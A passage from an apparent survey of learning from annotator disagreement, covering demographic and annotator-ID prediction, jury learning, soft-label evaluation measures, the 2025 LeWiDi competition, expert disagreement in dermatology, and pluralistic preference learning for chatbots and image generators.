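If people in the same demographic group labeled alike, developers could predict a new annotator's labels from a short questionnaire. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this with 2,614 American annotators who had judged the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment of texts. They trained the language model Llama 3 on four versions of the same data. The first contained only the text, the second added the annotator's age, gender, race and education, the third instead added an ID number for the annotator, and the fourth included all of these. They trained the model 30 times on each version so that they could distinguish small differences from chance.

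For annotators who also appeared in the training data, giving the model their demographics improved its predictions a little, and giving it their ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. With ID numbers, the model's predictions also came closer to the actual spread of ratings on the texts people disagreed on most.

For new annotators, neither ID numbers nor demographics helped noticeably. The ID numbers couldn't have helped, because they weren't in the training data. But demographics should have helped if the model had learned how, say, older women tend to judge politeness.

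To find out why demographics had helped with familiar annotators, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators who had a unique combination of characteristics with those who shared a common one. The improvement came mainly from annotators with unique combinations. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description works like an ID number, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

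This is good evidence against asking a model to imitate "a woman in her forties" and treating the answer as that group's opinion, but weaker evidence that groups never matter. In the running example, someone who knew only each annotator's group could guess 72% of the labels correctly, compared with 60% for someone who always guessed "not abusive". Few texts in a general dataset divide the groups this sharply. Orlikowski and colleagues note that earlier research found the strongest effects when the content concerned the annotator's own group, so averaging over thousands of ordinary texts could hide them.

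A 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues found conflicting results. Compared with using the text alone, adding annotators' demographics improved predictions, while adding their ID numbers made predictions worse. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the datasets or the design of the models may explain the difference, but nobody has established which.

Henderson and colleagues tested a looser kind of personal information, statements people had made about themselves in their comments. Of the categories tested, demographic statements helped most, raising F1 from 0.560 with no comments to 0.586. Attitudes raised it to 0.574, while past experiences and relationships made almost no difference. But the demographic category was broad enough to include "I'm an omnivore", and the classifier drew on identity statements like this more often than on age or gender. Using the five most similar comments worked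 better than using any category, and three-quarters of those comments contained none of the types of personal statement the researchers had searched for.

Ren and colleagues had no demographic information about their 23 annotators. Their results show how much a model can learn from people's labels alone, but not whether demographics would have added anything.

For now, a developer who wants to predict someone's labels should collect labels from that person before asking for their age and race. Demographics are still useful for choosing who is on a jury, and the model can still predict each juror's labels from that person's own past labels.

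### Whose labels are hardest to predict

All of this assumes that the models predict everyone about equally well. Lowmanstone and colleagues checked this by running 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, some of them from LeWiDi, a competition for models that learn from disagreement. The algorithms included separate output layers, annotator vectors and simple averages. For each annotator, the researchers calculated how often other people disagreed with that person's labels and what share of the texts the person had left unlabeled. They then used a regression to relate these two quantities to the algorithms' errors:

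| Change of one standard deviation | Change in error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator disagrees more with others | +0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Annotator labels fewer of the texts | +0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

Error here means the squared error divided by the square of the scale's range. For yes-or-no predictions of yes-or-no labels, an increase of 0.025 means 2.5 more wrong answers per hundred. That is a small increase for somebody who disagrees slightly with the others, but it adds up for somebody who often disagrees. Leaving out any one family of algorithms, including the simple averages, made little difference.

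The second row is surprising, since a model should have more trouble with people who gave it fewer labels, as it did on GoEmotions. The finding is probably least reliable for the people with the fewest labels. Only 5% of the labels went into the test set, so someone with 20 labels would have about one in it, and the regression gave less weight to people with few test labels. The study is also correlational, so it doesn't show what would happen if a particular person withheld their labels.

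Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want high performance should focus on guidelines that increase agreement. But if the guidelines only teach annotators to set aside their own views, models will get higher scores without serving dissenters any better.

The first row is a problem for jury learning, because the people developers most want on the jury may be the ones the model predicts worst. In the running example, suppose the model shifts its predictions for everyone in the targeted group partway toward the majority view, so that it predicts "abusive" for 60% of them instead of 80%. The half-and-half jury then gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%, and the verdict changes back to "not abusive". Lowmanstone and colleagues measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so nobody knows how often this happens. Before relying on a jury, developers could check the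 model's predictions against labels that real members of the group give to new comments.

### Who sets the weights

Even if the predictions were perfect, a platform would still have to remove the comment or leave it up. Each method leaves somebody with a choice to make:

| Method | Output for the running example | What somebody still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 40% "abusive" | The percentage at which to remove a comment |
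| Output layers or annotator vectors | A predicted label for each annotator | How to combine the labels |
| Jury learning | 55% "abusive" for a half-and-half jury | Who gets the seats |
| Examples of past labels | One person's probable label | Whose examples to show |

Projects that train on a single label per item choose whose views the model reflects when they recruit annotators and take a vote. Methods that train on disagreeing labels move this choice to a later stage, where it is easier to see and change. Davani and colleagues let whoever uses the model decide how to combine labels, and point out that an international platform could adjust one model to different local values. Gordon and colleagues say that machine-learning practitioners are responsible for deciding whose views a model reflects.

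In the running example, if w is the targeted group's share of the votes, the verdict is "abusive" when:

w × 80% + (1 − w) × 30% > 50%

This is true when w is more than 40%. The group makes up 20% of the population, so its members need more than twice their proportional weight to get the comment removed. Some people would call that fair, since the comment is about them, others would call it rigging the vote, and improving the model wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

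Small details can also decide the result. In an invented scenario from Gordon and colleagues, members of an online community agree to reserve four of the 12 seats for the group that a news story concerns. If that rule is applied to the running example and the other eight seats go to people from outside the group, the expected share of "abusive" votes is 47%. If those seats go to people drawn from the whole population, some of whom will also belong to the group, the share is 53%. Few people who voted to reserve four seats would realize that the outcome still depended on how the other eight were filled.

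The software helps developers understand their choice by showing how different juries would decide. It also lets a company try juries until it finds one that removes as few comments as the company wants. Gordon and colleagues say the benefits depend on "a well-intentioned actor". In their scenario, the platform's founder picks the first jury alone and only later invites the community to test others and agree on one. It would be safer to agree on the rule with the people affected first, try it on a small set of comments, and publish it along with any later changes.

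A filter that affects only one reader, like the Uli browser tool, avoids much of this problem. Each reader could choose a jury or supply a few labels of their own. The company would still have to choose a default for readers who do neither.

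## Testing a model when annotators disagree

Developers usually test a model by counting how often its answers match the majority labels. In the running example, 40% of people find a comment abusive, so the majority label is "not abusive". Suppose model A gives "abusive" a probability of 5% and model B gives it 40%. Both models choose "not abusive", and the test marks both as correct, although A has nearly ruled out a view that two people in five hold. Other measures separate them:

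| Measure | Model A (5%) | Model B (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the majority label | Correct | Correct |
| Cross-entropy | 1.23 | 0.67 |
| Manhattan distance | 0.70 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.10 | 0 |
| People who agree with the model's answer | 60% | 60% |

B describes public opinion much better than A, so a platform that shows moderators the percentage would have good reason to prefer it. But if the platform needs only a yes or no, the two models give the same result, and no single answer can match more than 60% of people.

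### The distance between two distributions

The simplest way to compare a model's probabilities with the annotators' choices is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences for each category:

distance = Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

As before, pₖ is the share of annotators who chose category k, and qₖ is the model's probability for it. For model A, the distance is |0.40 − 0.05| + |0.60 − 0.95| = 0.70. The distance can range from 0 to 2, and with two categories it is always twice the model's error on either category's share.

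Jensen-Shannon divergence first averages the two distributions to get a midpoint m, then measures how far each one is from it:

JS = ½ Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ/mₖ)

It is zero for a perfect match and can't exceed about 0.69 with natural logarithms. *Perspectives in Play* used this measure for its soft-label results.

Cross-entropy is harder to interpret because a perfect prediction doesn't score zero when annotators disagree. Model B matches the annotators' split exactly and still scores 0.67. If everyone agreed about another comment and a model gave their answer a probability of 70%, it would score 0.36, which looks better. Cross-entropy can still rank two models on the same comments.

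On an ordered scale, the size of an error also matters. If every annotator rates a comment 4 out of 5 for offensiveness, a model that puts all its probability on 5 is much closer than one that puts it all on 1, yet the Manhattan distance is 2 for both. The Wasserstein distance multiplies the misplaced probability by how far it would have to move to match the annotators' ratings, so it is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second.

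Plank also describes checking whether a model is most uncertain about the items that divide people most. This check is useful, but a model that gave the running example a 60% probability of "abusive" would have exactly the right uncertainty but predict the wrong majority label.

All these distances depend on how many people labeled each item. If a project draws five annotators at random for the running example, their share of "abusive" labels will often be 20% or 60%. A model that predicted the true figure of 40% would then have an average Manhattan distance of about 0.33 from the test labels, from sampling error alone.

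### Scores for annotators and groups

If a model predicts each annotator's label separately, developers can count how many of those predictions are wrong. In the running example, such a model could in principle predict every annotator's label correctly, which is impossible for a model that gives only one answer.

Developers can also score each group separately, because a perfect overall score can hide a large error in estimating the targeted group's judgments. Model B's estimate of 40% has an overall distance of zero, but 80% of the targeted group find the comment abusive, so its distance for that group is 0.80. For everyone else, the distance is only 0.20. The answer "not abusive" matches 70% of other people and 20% of the targeted group.

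Comparing a model with a typical person can also mislead. Two people drawn at random agree about this comment 52% of the time, while a program that always answers "not abusive" agrees with 60% of people. The program scores higher than the average person because its answer matches the majority's, even though it has learned nothing about abuse.

### Removing people's disagreement with themselves

Some disagreement is only inconsistency. The same person may call a comment toxic on Monday and harmless on Friday, and it would be unfair to penalize a model for that. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, proposed removing this inconsistency before scoring. They compare a model with each annotator's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if they could judge the item many times without remembering their earlier answers. The procedure is:

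1. Find annotators who labeled the same item twice, and calculate r, the share of these pairs in which the two labels differ.
2. Work out f, the chance that any one label differs from the primary label. With two categories, a pair differs when exactly one of its labels has flipped, so r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
3. Correct the share p of annotators who chose a label: p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f), counting any negative result as zero.
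4. Draw about ten labels per item from the corrected shares, and score the model against them with any ordinary measure.

Few annotators label every item twice, so Gordon and colleagues pooled items with similar splits. In Jigsaw, a set of 1.8 million online comments, annotators who saw a comment twice changed their answer 29.1% of the time if 55–60% of its labels were "toxic". That makes f about 0.18. If annotators were equally inconsistent about the running example, the correction would reduce the estimated share who find it abusive from 40% to 35%, and the best single answer would match 65% of annotators.

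Gordon and colleagues then calculated how well a model could do if it always gave the majority answer:

| Task | Best accuracy against the raw labels | Best accuracy after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the credibility of articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Rating web pages for adult content | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Naming the object in an image | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Choosing the meaning of an ambiguous word | 98.7% | 99.7% |

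The toxicity test used ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one. A model with a popular design scored 0.973 against majority labels but only 0.726 against the corrected labels. Always giving the majority answer would have scored 0.734, so better training on majority labels could hardly have helped. The models of 2021 are long out of date, but this limit comes from the annotators, so it would also apply to a newer model that gives everyone the same answer.

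The drop from 0.973 may be somewhat exaggerated. The model's recall against majority labels was 0.827, so a score based only on its yes-or-no decisions could not have exceeded about 0.91. The 0.973 must therefore come from the model's graded scores, but the method is meant to judge final decisions.

Gordon and colleagues tested the correction on 2,662 cases in which the same person had labeled a comment at least three times. Using a single label per person, the correction closed only 27% of the gap between the uncorrected accuracy and the accuracy based on those people's most frequent labels.

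The correction also always favors the majority. If 10% of annotators object to a comment and f is 0.10, the formula sets the share of objectors to zero, even if those people would object every time. Pooling items with similar splits reduces this risk, because people change their minds less about items on which nearly everyone agrees, but it doesn't distinguish a consistent minority from a few slips.

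### The 2025 LeWiDi competition

Researchers have compared the newer measures most thoroughly in LeWiDi, short for "Learning With Disagreements". Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe its third edition, for which 15 teams submitted predictions. There were four datasets:

| Dataset | Question for annotators | Items | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | How sarcastic is this reply, from 1 to 6? | 7,036 | 872, with 4 to 6 per item |
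| MultiPICo | Is this reply ironic? (nine languages) | 18,778 | 506, with about 5 per item |
| Paraphrase | How close in meaning are these questions, from −5 to 5? | 500 | The same 4 throughout |
| VariErr NLI | Does the statement follow from the text, contradict it or neither? | 500 | The same 4 throughout |

Teams could enter two tracks. In the soft-label track, they predicted how annotators would divide, and the organizers used Manhattan distance for the irony and VariErr data and Wasserstein distance for the two ordered scales. In the perspectivist track, teams predicted each annotator's label. The score was the share of wrong predictions or, for ordered scales, the average miss as a fraction of the scale. The organizers also ran two simple baselines, one that guessed at random and one that always gave the most frequent answer in the training data. Lower scores are better throughout:

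| Track and dataset | Best team | Best score | Most frequent answer | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels, sarcasm | Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Soft labels, irony | Opt-ICL | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Soft labels, paraphrase | twinhter | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 |
| Soft labels, VariErr | twinhter | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.676 |
| Each annotator, sarcasm | Opt-ICL | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.352 |
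| Each annotator, irony | Opt-ICL | 0.289 | 0.316 | 0.499 |
| Each annotator, paraphrase | twinhter | 0.080 | 0.362 | 0.367 |
| Each annotator, VariErr | twinhter | 0.124 | 0.345 | 0.497 |

Opt-ICL came first overall in both tracks, followed by DeMeVa and twinhter. Some of the top scores in the soft-label track were statistical ties. On irony, for example, Opt-ICL tied for first with PromotionGo, a team that enlarged its training data by translating texts into another language and back and trained its models to minimize the competition's scoring measure.

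On irony, the best system's Manhattan distance of 0.422 means that its estimate of the share of people who saw irony was off by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for the baseline. With about five annotators per item, some of that error is sampling noise. But in the perspectivist track, only Opt-ICL did significantly better than assuming that each annotator would give their usual answer. That baseline came fifth overall, ahead of six of the other ten entries.

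The winner, Opt-ICL, trained a language model on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement, then on each competition dataset. To predict a person's label, it put as many of that person's past labels as possible into the prompt. DeMeVa used ten per annotator. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding up predictions for individuals also gave competitive soft labels. All three leading teams produced their soft labels this way. These results are stronger evidence for prompting with past labels than the preliminary experiments that Lowmanstone and colleagues abandoned. Past labels greatly improved Opt-ICL's results, while demographics had a negligible effect. Another team, McMaster, found that nationality and ethnicity did help its smaller model.

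Twinhter, which used a BERT model, beat much larger language models on the two 500-item datasets. Annotators had explained their labels in both datasets, and the leading systems used those explanations as input. An explanation such as "the text never mentions a price" nearly reveals the label. If a system sees the explanations for the items it has to predict, its score is weak evidence of how well it would do on new items that nobody has explained.

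All the annotators in the test also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well any of these systems would predict a new person's labels.

### Ten attempts at the same item

Language models often do better at mathematics when they make several attempts and a second model picks the best. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, tried this on the competition data. They had the model Qwen3-32B predict how annotators would divide on each item, ten times over, with its reasoning written out in steps. They then compared three ways of using the ten answers, with these Wasserstein distances on the training data:

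| Method | Sarcasm | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| Average of ten attempts | 0.91 | 1.78 |
| Attempt whose reasoning a judge model rated highest | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| Attempt closest to the annotators' real labels | 0.51 | 1.29 |

Averaging helped on all four datasets. The last row is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the labels, but it shows that the ten often included good answers that the judge didn't select. The same method increased correct answers by 14% and 18% on two sets of mathematics problems.

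Ruiz and colleagues suggest that the model's developers had trained it to reason about mathematics and code, not about how people interpret a remark. Its reasoning about annotators was vaguer and much shorter, which gave the judge less to assess. Another, simpler difficulty may be that, whereas a mistake in algebra makes a step wrong, a statement like "some readers will take this as a joke" can be sound whether the true share is 10% or 60%.

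In the perspectivist track, the team had the model predict each annotator's label ten times and took a vote. This helped slightly, but the system still got 41% of the irony labels wrong, compared with 32% for the baseline. The experiment used one mid-sized model from 2025, so newer models may well do better.

### When the winner depends on the measure

Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025), in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, compared five versions of one model that differed only in what they knew about the annotators. The results on sarcasm had a different winner for each measure:

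| What the model knows about an annotator | Average distance (lower is better) | F1 (%) | ROC AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID number | 0.228 | 23.1 | **67.2** |
| Demographics | 0.232 | 23.4 | 66.4 |
| Labeling habits | 0.229 | 23.2 | 64.9 |
| Habits and ID number | 0.227 | **23.8** | 65.2 |
| Habits and demographics | **0.226** | 23.4 | 65.4 |

This is partly expected, because F1 counts only exact matches while the distance gives credit for coming close. But chance could explain the small gaps in the first two columns. On irony, Sarumi and colleagues conclude that the version with habits and demographics was best on every measure, yet it had the highest error rate of the five when the same measure was applied to different items, those in the competition's hidden test set.

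Evaluation measures sometimes agree. *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023) found that a version of F1 for soft labels ranked systems in the same order as a standard distance between distributions.

Changing the test labels can matter more than changing the formula. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) tested image classifiers against their original labels and then against new human ones. Models trained on synthetic labels did 23–32% worse on the new labels, while models trained on human labels generally improved. *Threading the Needle* (2025) compared four datasets that different groups of people had labeled for the same kind of task as VariErr. The percentages shifted from group to group, but the labels kept the same order of popularity in 43.3% of comparisons, so the paper recommends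 scoring the order as well, even though it changed in more than half of them. With only two categories, the order shows only which label has the majority, so it would not separate models A and B.

A team should therefore choose its measure based on what the model will do, and before seeing the results. Otherwise it can report whichever measure favors its own model.

Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, think current tests cover too little. They propose that a model should:

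1. Recognize when an item needs more than one answer.
2. Tell whether the item is ambiguous, because information is missing, or "polyphonic", because people judge the same meaning differently.
3. Identify what in the item causes the difference.
4. Predict the different answers correctly.
5. Match how common each answer is.
6. Represent all relevant perspectives, including those of minorities.
7. Convey this without overwhelming the user.

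The running example is polyphonic, since everybody understands the comment. Model B meets the fifth criterion perfectly but not the third, because a percentage doesn't show what in the comment divides people. Khurana and colleagues examined the experiments in 64 papers and found that researchers had especially neglected the second and seventh criteria. They admit that the last two criteria can conflict, because a reply that lists every view may be useless to the reader. The third criterion will also take a lot of work to test, since somebody has to record why annotators disagreed.

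### Asking annotators to check one another

Recorded reasons can also help separate mistakes from real differences, which Plank had listed as an open problem. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of texts, mostly chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. The annotators labeled whether the second text followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a sentence explaining each label. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who wrote it.

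Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation. In one pair, the first text says that a newspaper's price for inserts "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second says that inserts can cost as much as $5. The annotators had given all three labels:

- **Follows:** the only person who chose this rejected their own explanation, as did the other three. It is an error.
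- **Neither:** two people explained that the text gives a lowest price but no highest price. All four accepted both explanations.
- **Contradicts:** one person wrote that the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. That person later rejected this explanation, but two others accepted it. By the strict definition, it is an error too.

In the last case, one person's change of mind outweighs, under this definition, the judgment of two people who still find the reasoning sound. The opposite can also happen, since someone who misreads a text the same way twice will approve their own mistake. Still, asking the person who gave a label is a better way to find out whether it was a slip than taking a vote.

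By this definition, 129 of the 878 different labels the items received (about 15%) were errors. With the errors removed, items still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so much of the variation was real. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* uses the same data as a test case because the annotators judged everything twice, which shows how consistent each of them is.

The method took each annotator about 41 hours over both rounds, or roughly 20 minutes per item across the four of them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore tested shortcuts, using each to pick the 100 labels most likely to be errors. Random picks would include about 15 real errors. Picking the labels least popular among 100 earlier crowdworkers found 35, and using the other annotators' judgments of the explanations found 47. GPT-4, which also read the explanations, found 46. So a rare label is more likely than others to be a mistake,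 but most of the 100 rarest labels were not mistakes.

### When the annotators are experts

Even experts disagree on tasks that seem to have a correct answer. In dermatology, a doctor who sees a photograph of a rash often lists several possible conditions, but test sets usually contain one diagnosis drawn from several doctors' lists. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) separates two reasons to doubt that diagnosis. The doctors' judgments may be unreliable, or the photograph may not show enough for anyone to be sure.

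Stutz and colleagues use the doctors' lists to generate many plausible sets of probabilities for the conditions, instead of choosing one diagnosis. They score the model against every set and average the results. Suppose most doctors put eczema first for a certain rash, but some put psoriasis first, and eczema comes out as the most likely condition in 70% of the sets. A model that answers "eczema" would score 1 on an ordinary test and 0.7 on this one. The researchers find that ordinary tests make models look better than they are, and so understate the risk of a wrong diagnosis.

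Unlike the abusive comment, the rash usually has a cause that a biopsy or a follow-up visit might reveal. The spread of diagnoses therefore measures the doctors' uncertainty, and a patient's diagnosis shouldn't depend on which one people like them prefer.

A test like this needs each doctor's separate answers. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) set out to compare models with individual dermatologists, starting with 318 cases that three of them had considered clear enough to grade. The public data did not neatly separate the three doctors' diagnoses, so the researchers had to reconstruct which doctor had made each one and could use only 78 cases. Compared with the 240 excluded cases, these had more diagnoses per case and the doctors were less confident about them, so the results may not apply to easier cases.

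Disagreement can also affect what researchers conclude about people. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, Kellert, Kondury and colleagues (2026) studied 6,323 answers to questions about COVID-19 from 299 people in Ecuador and Peru, many of them in Indigenous communities. Four American undergraduates scored the answers from 0 to 1 against official health guidance. Differences between questions accounted for 34% of the variation in scores, and differences between annotators for only 1%. Kellert and colleagues conclude from this that disagreement comes mainly from difficult questions.

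That conclusion doesn't follow. If most people got one question wrong and another right, the scores would differ by question even if all four annotators agreed about every answer. The 1% shows that no annotator was much stricter than the others on average. The remaining 65% mixes their disagreements over particular answers with differences in what the respondents knew.

Kellert and colleagues' more useful finding is that the gap between city and rural residents varied with how well the annotators agreed on a question. Overall, city residents scored 0.70 and rural residents 0.64. The urban lead grew on questions with high agreement, reversed on those with medium agreement and vanished on those with low agreement. The effect of education disappeared on questions with medium agreement.

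They argue that averaging hides these reversals and that keeping the disagreement is statistically necessary. Averaging does hide them, but each group contains different questions, and the annotators scored only 18 questions in all. Rural respondents may have known more about the subjects in the middle group. A breakdown by question would help show whether the topic or the annotators' disagreement caused the reversals.

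## Plural human feedback for language and image models

Developers can't list every acceptable reply to a message, so they ask people which of several replies is best and train a chatbot on their choices. Each choice is a label, and people disagree about replies at least as much as they disagree about what counts as abuse. Most developers pool these choices, much as a vote does.

### From comparisons to a reward

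The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. The model writes two or more replies to the same message.
2. An annotator picks the best one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score that fits the annotators' choices.
4. They adjust the first model so that its replies earn higher scores.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. If u(a) and u(b) are the scores of two replies, then:

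P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training minimizes cross-entropy, as it does with soft labels, so the best-fitting scores reproduce the share p of annotators who preferred a:

u(a) − u(b) = ln(p / (1 − p))

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who write "I'm struggling with a loss" to a chatbot. Some want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If the two groups are the same size and everyone always chooses their own kind of reply, p is 50% and the scores are equal. The scores would also be equal if nobody cared which reply they got, but here everyone does. If 60% want the secular reply, its score is 0.41 higher, as if everyone mildly preferred it. The fourth step then pushes the chatbot toward secular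 replies for all users. Developers usually limit how far training can move the model, but the reward does not encourage it to serve the other 40%.

The formula also doesn't account for how much a choice matters to people. In an example from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income students, who prefer other content to information about grants for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes, and other content is worth 1 point to each of them and nothing to the rest. Information about grants is worth 10 points to each low-income student and nothing to the others. The average benefit is 2 points for the grant information and 0.8 for the other content. But because 80% of students choose the other content, the formula gives it a reward 1.39 higher.

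Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that training a reward model on pooled preferences ranks replies by their Borda count, the rule that WeBuildAI used to allocate food donations. Here, a reply's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies. The proof assumes plenty of data, pairs drawn evenly from all the replies, and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores.

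As a result, pooling can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank a secular reply first, a religious one second and a list of bereavement services third. The other 40% rank the religious reply first, the list second and the secular reply third. The secular reply wins 60% of its comparisons. The religious reply beats the secular one 40% of the time and the list every time, for an average of 70%, so it gets the higher reward. Without the list, the secular reply would have come first. The ranking therefore depends on which other replies the developers chose to show. Annotators can also manipulate it, as voters can with any Borda count.

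Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest predicting a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. In data where some annotators had looked for the more helpful reply and others for the more harmless one, the ranges showed where these aims conflicted. Penalizing uncertain scores made the reward model much less likely to favor replies to prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. Like a soft label, a wide range shows that there is a conflict but not who is on each side.

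### Three targets for a plural model

If a single pooled reward is the wrong goal, developers need another one. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three. The table applies them to the running example, in which 80% of the targeted group and 40% of the whole population find a comment abusive:

| Target | What the model does | Asked whether the comment is abusive |
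|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Gives the whole range of reasonable answers | Explains why some people find it abusive and others don't |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers faithfully from a requested perspective | Says "abusive" when asked for the targeted group's majority view |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | Says "abusive" 40% of the time |

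The first takes its name from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. This target suits requests for advice, but it can produce false balance by giving a fringe view as much space as a well-supported one. Somebody also has to decide which answers are reasonable.

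Steerable models suit people who want a tool that fits their own values, but a broad instruction such as "answer as a member of this group" encourages stereotyped answers. Developers also have to decide which perspectives to refuse. Davani and Prabhakaran, at Google, suggest that keeping some baseline values, such as universal human rights, may sometimes be better than adapting to local ones.

Distributional models are useful for testing a survey before giving it to real people. They would be poorly suited to giving advice, because a person who asks once gets one answer, in effect chosen at random. They would also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to how common those opinions are in the population. A single reply can't fully meet both this target and the Overton one, so developers have to choose between them based on how the model will be used.

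Recent work has made the first two targets more practical. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a general model with several trained on particular communities, and used another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trained one small model to give the range of answers. For steering, *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models follow an organization's policy when they make decisions for it. In one domain, models that followed the policy to very different degrees had similar accuracy. A model can therefore reach the decisions an organization wants without applying the organization's values, and may go wrong in new kinds of cases.

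### Pictures of public spaces in Montréal

Image generators can learn from comparisons too. Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *LIVS*, wanted one that reflected what people in Montréal look for in streets, parks and squares. They contacted 100 community organizations, including disability groups, faith groups and neighborhood councils, and worked with 30 of them over two years:

1. **Criteria.** In six workshops, 28 people compared photographs of real public spaces and described their reactions, which produced 634 concepts. The project merged these into 35, and participants then ranked and refined them into six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.
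2. **Prompts.** Another 24 people, working in groups with architects and computer scientists, wrote 440 descriptions of scenes. The language model GPT-4o added about 2,900.
3. **Images.** The generator Stable Diffusion XL made up to 20 images for each description, and a program kept the four that differed most. After quality checks, 13,462 images remained.
4. **Comparisons.** Eighteen participants looked at pairs of images. For each of three criteria, drawn at random from the six, they moved a slider toward the better image or left it in the middle. This produced 37,710 usable comparisons.
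5. **Training.** The researchers used 35,510 comparisons to adjust the generator with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model.

DPO needs one winner per pair, so the researchers took a majority vote across the criteria. If a participant preferred the left image for comfort and invitingness but the right one for accessibility, the training data recorded only that the left image won. A wheelchair user's ratings could therefore help train the generator to produce images of pleasant squares with steps at the entrance.

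This vote merged one person's judgments on different criteria, before the training pooled the choices of different people. It discarded which image the participant preferred on each criterion and how far they had moved the slider, and training made no use of neutral answers. The label also depended partly on chance, because only three of the six criteria, drawn at random, appeared on screen. If a participant would prefer the left image on four criteria and the right image on the other two, both of those two appear in 20% of draws, and the label becomes "right". The researchers had good reason to show fewer criteria, since participants in the pilot found six tiring and had less room on the screen for the images.

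In a final workshop, participants compared the adjusted generator with the original. They preferred the adjusted one 700 times and the original 300 times, and gave 1,100 neutral answers. (The 2025 paper reports a total of 2,200, but these counts add up to 2,100, the total Mushkani (2026) gives in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*.) Participants chose the adjusted generator in 70% of the comparisons where they stated a preference, but in only a third of all comparisons.

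The adjusted generator's images had clearer walkways and better seating, but did not consistently include ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages. Comfort and invitingness, on which participants had expressed the most preferences, improved more than inclusivity and diversity. Most participants favored the adjusted generator at least slightly, but two who had joined after the main workshops showed no preference. Two people are too few to prove anything, but the others may have been partly recognizing features they had learned to look for together.

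A neutral answer could mean that the two images looked nearly the same, or that one was better in some ways and worse in others. Some participants said that symbolic signs of inclusion were hard to see in a picture. Descriptions written by GPT-4o drew more neutral answers than those written by people, perhaps because they were less specific. More varied images would help when the two look too similar, but not with things that a picture can't show.

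In a 2026 paper, Mushkani proposes that cities treat a high share of neutral answers as a reason to review a system or narrow its use. Mushkani also notes that prompts about safety can produce images with police or security guards, which won't look safe to people whom the police treat badly. A winning image could settle a dispute about what "safety" means without anyone discussing it. Mushkani later used the project as an example of how a model's output can improve despite ontological flattening.

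### Who gives the feedback

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, to find out how much it matters for chatbots which people give the feedback. Participants first answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a language model. The researchers then asked them to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, in about 50 words or fewer so that length would not decide the result. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

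Model rankings varied with the participants and the topic. Mistral-7b rose seven places among participants in Africa, llama-7b fell seven in Asia, and palm-2 fell four in the United States. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial topics but poorly in open conversation, while claude-2 did the opposite. Some of this variation is probably noise, because samples of 100 people did not clearly separate the top ten models. People in different places also asked different questions. But people still disagreed when they asked the same question, as when seven religious and seven nonreligious people asked whether God exists.

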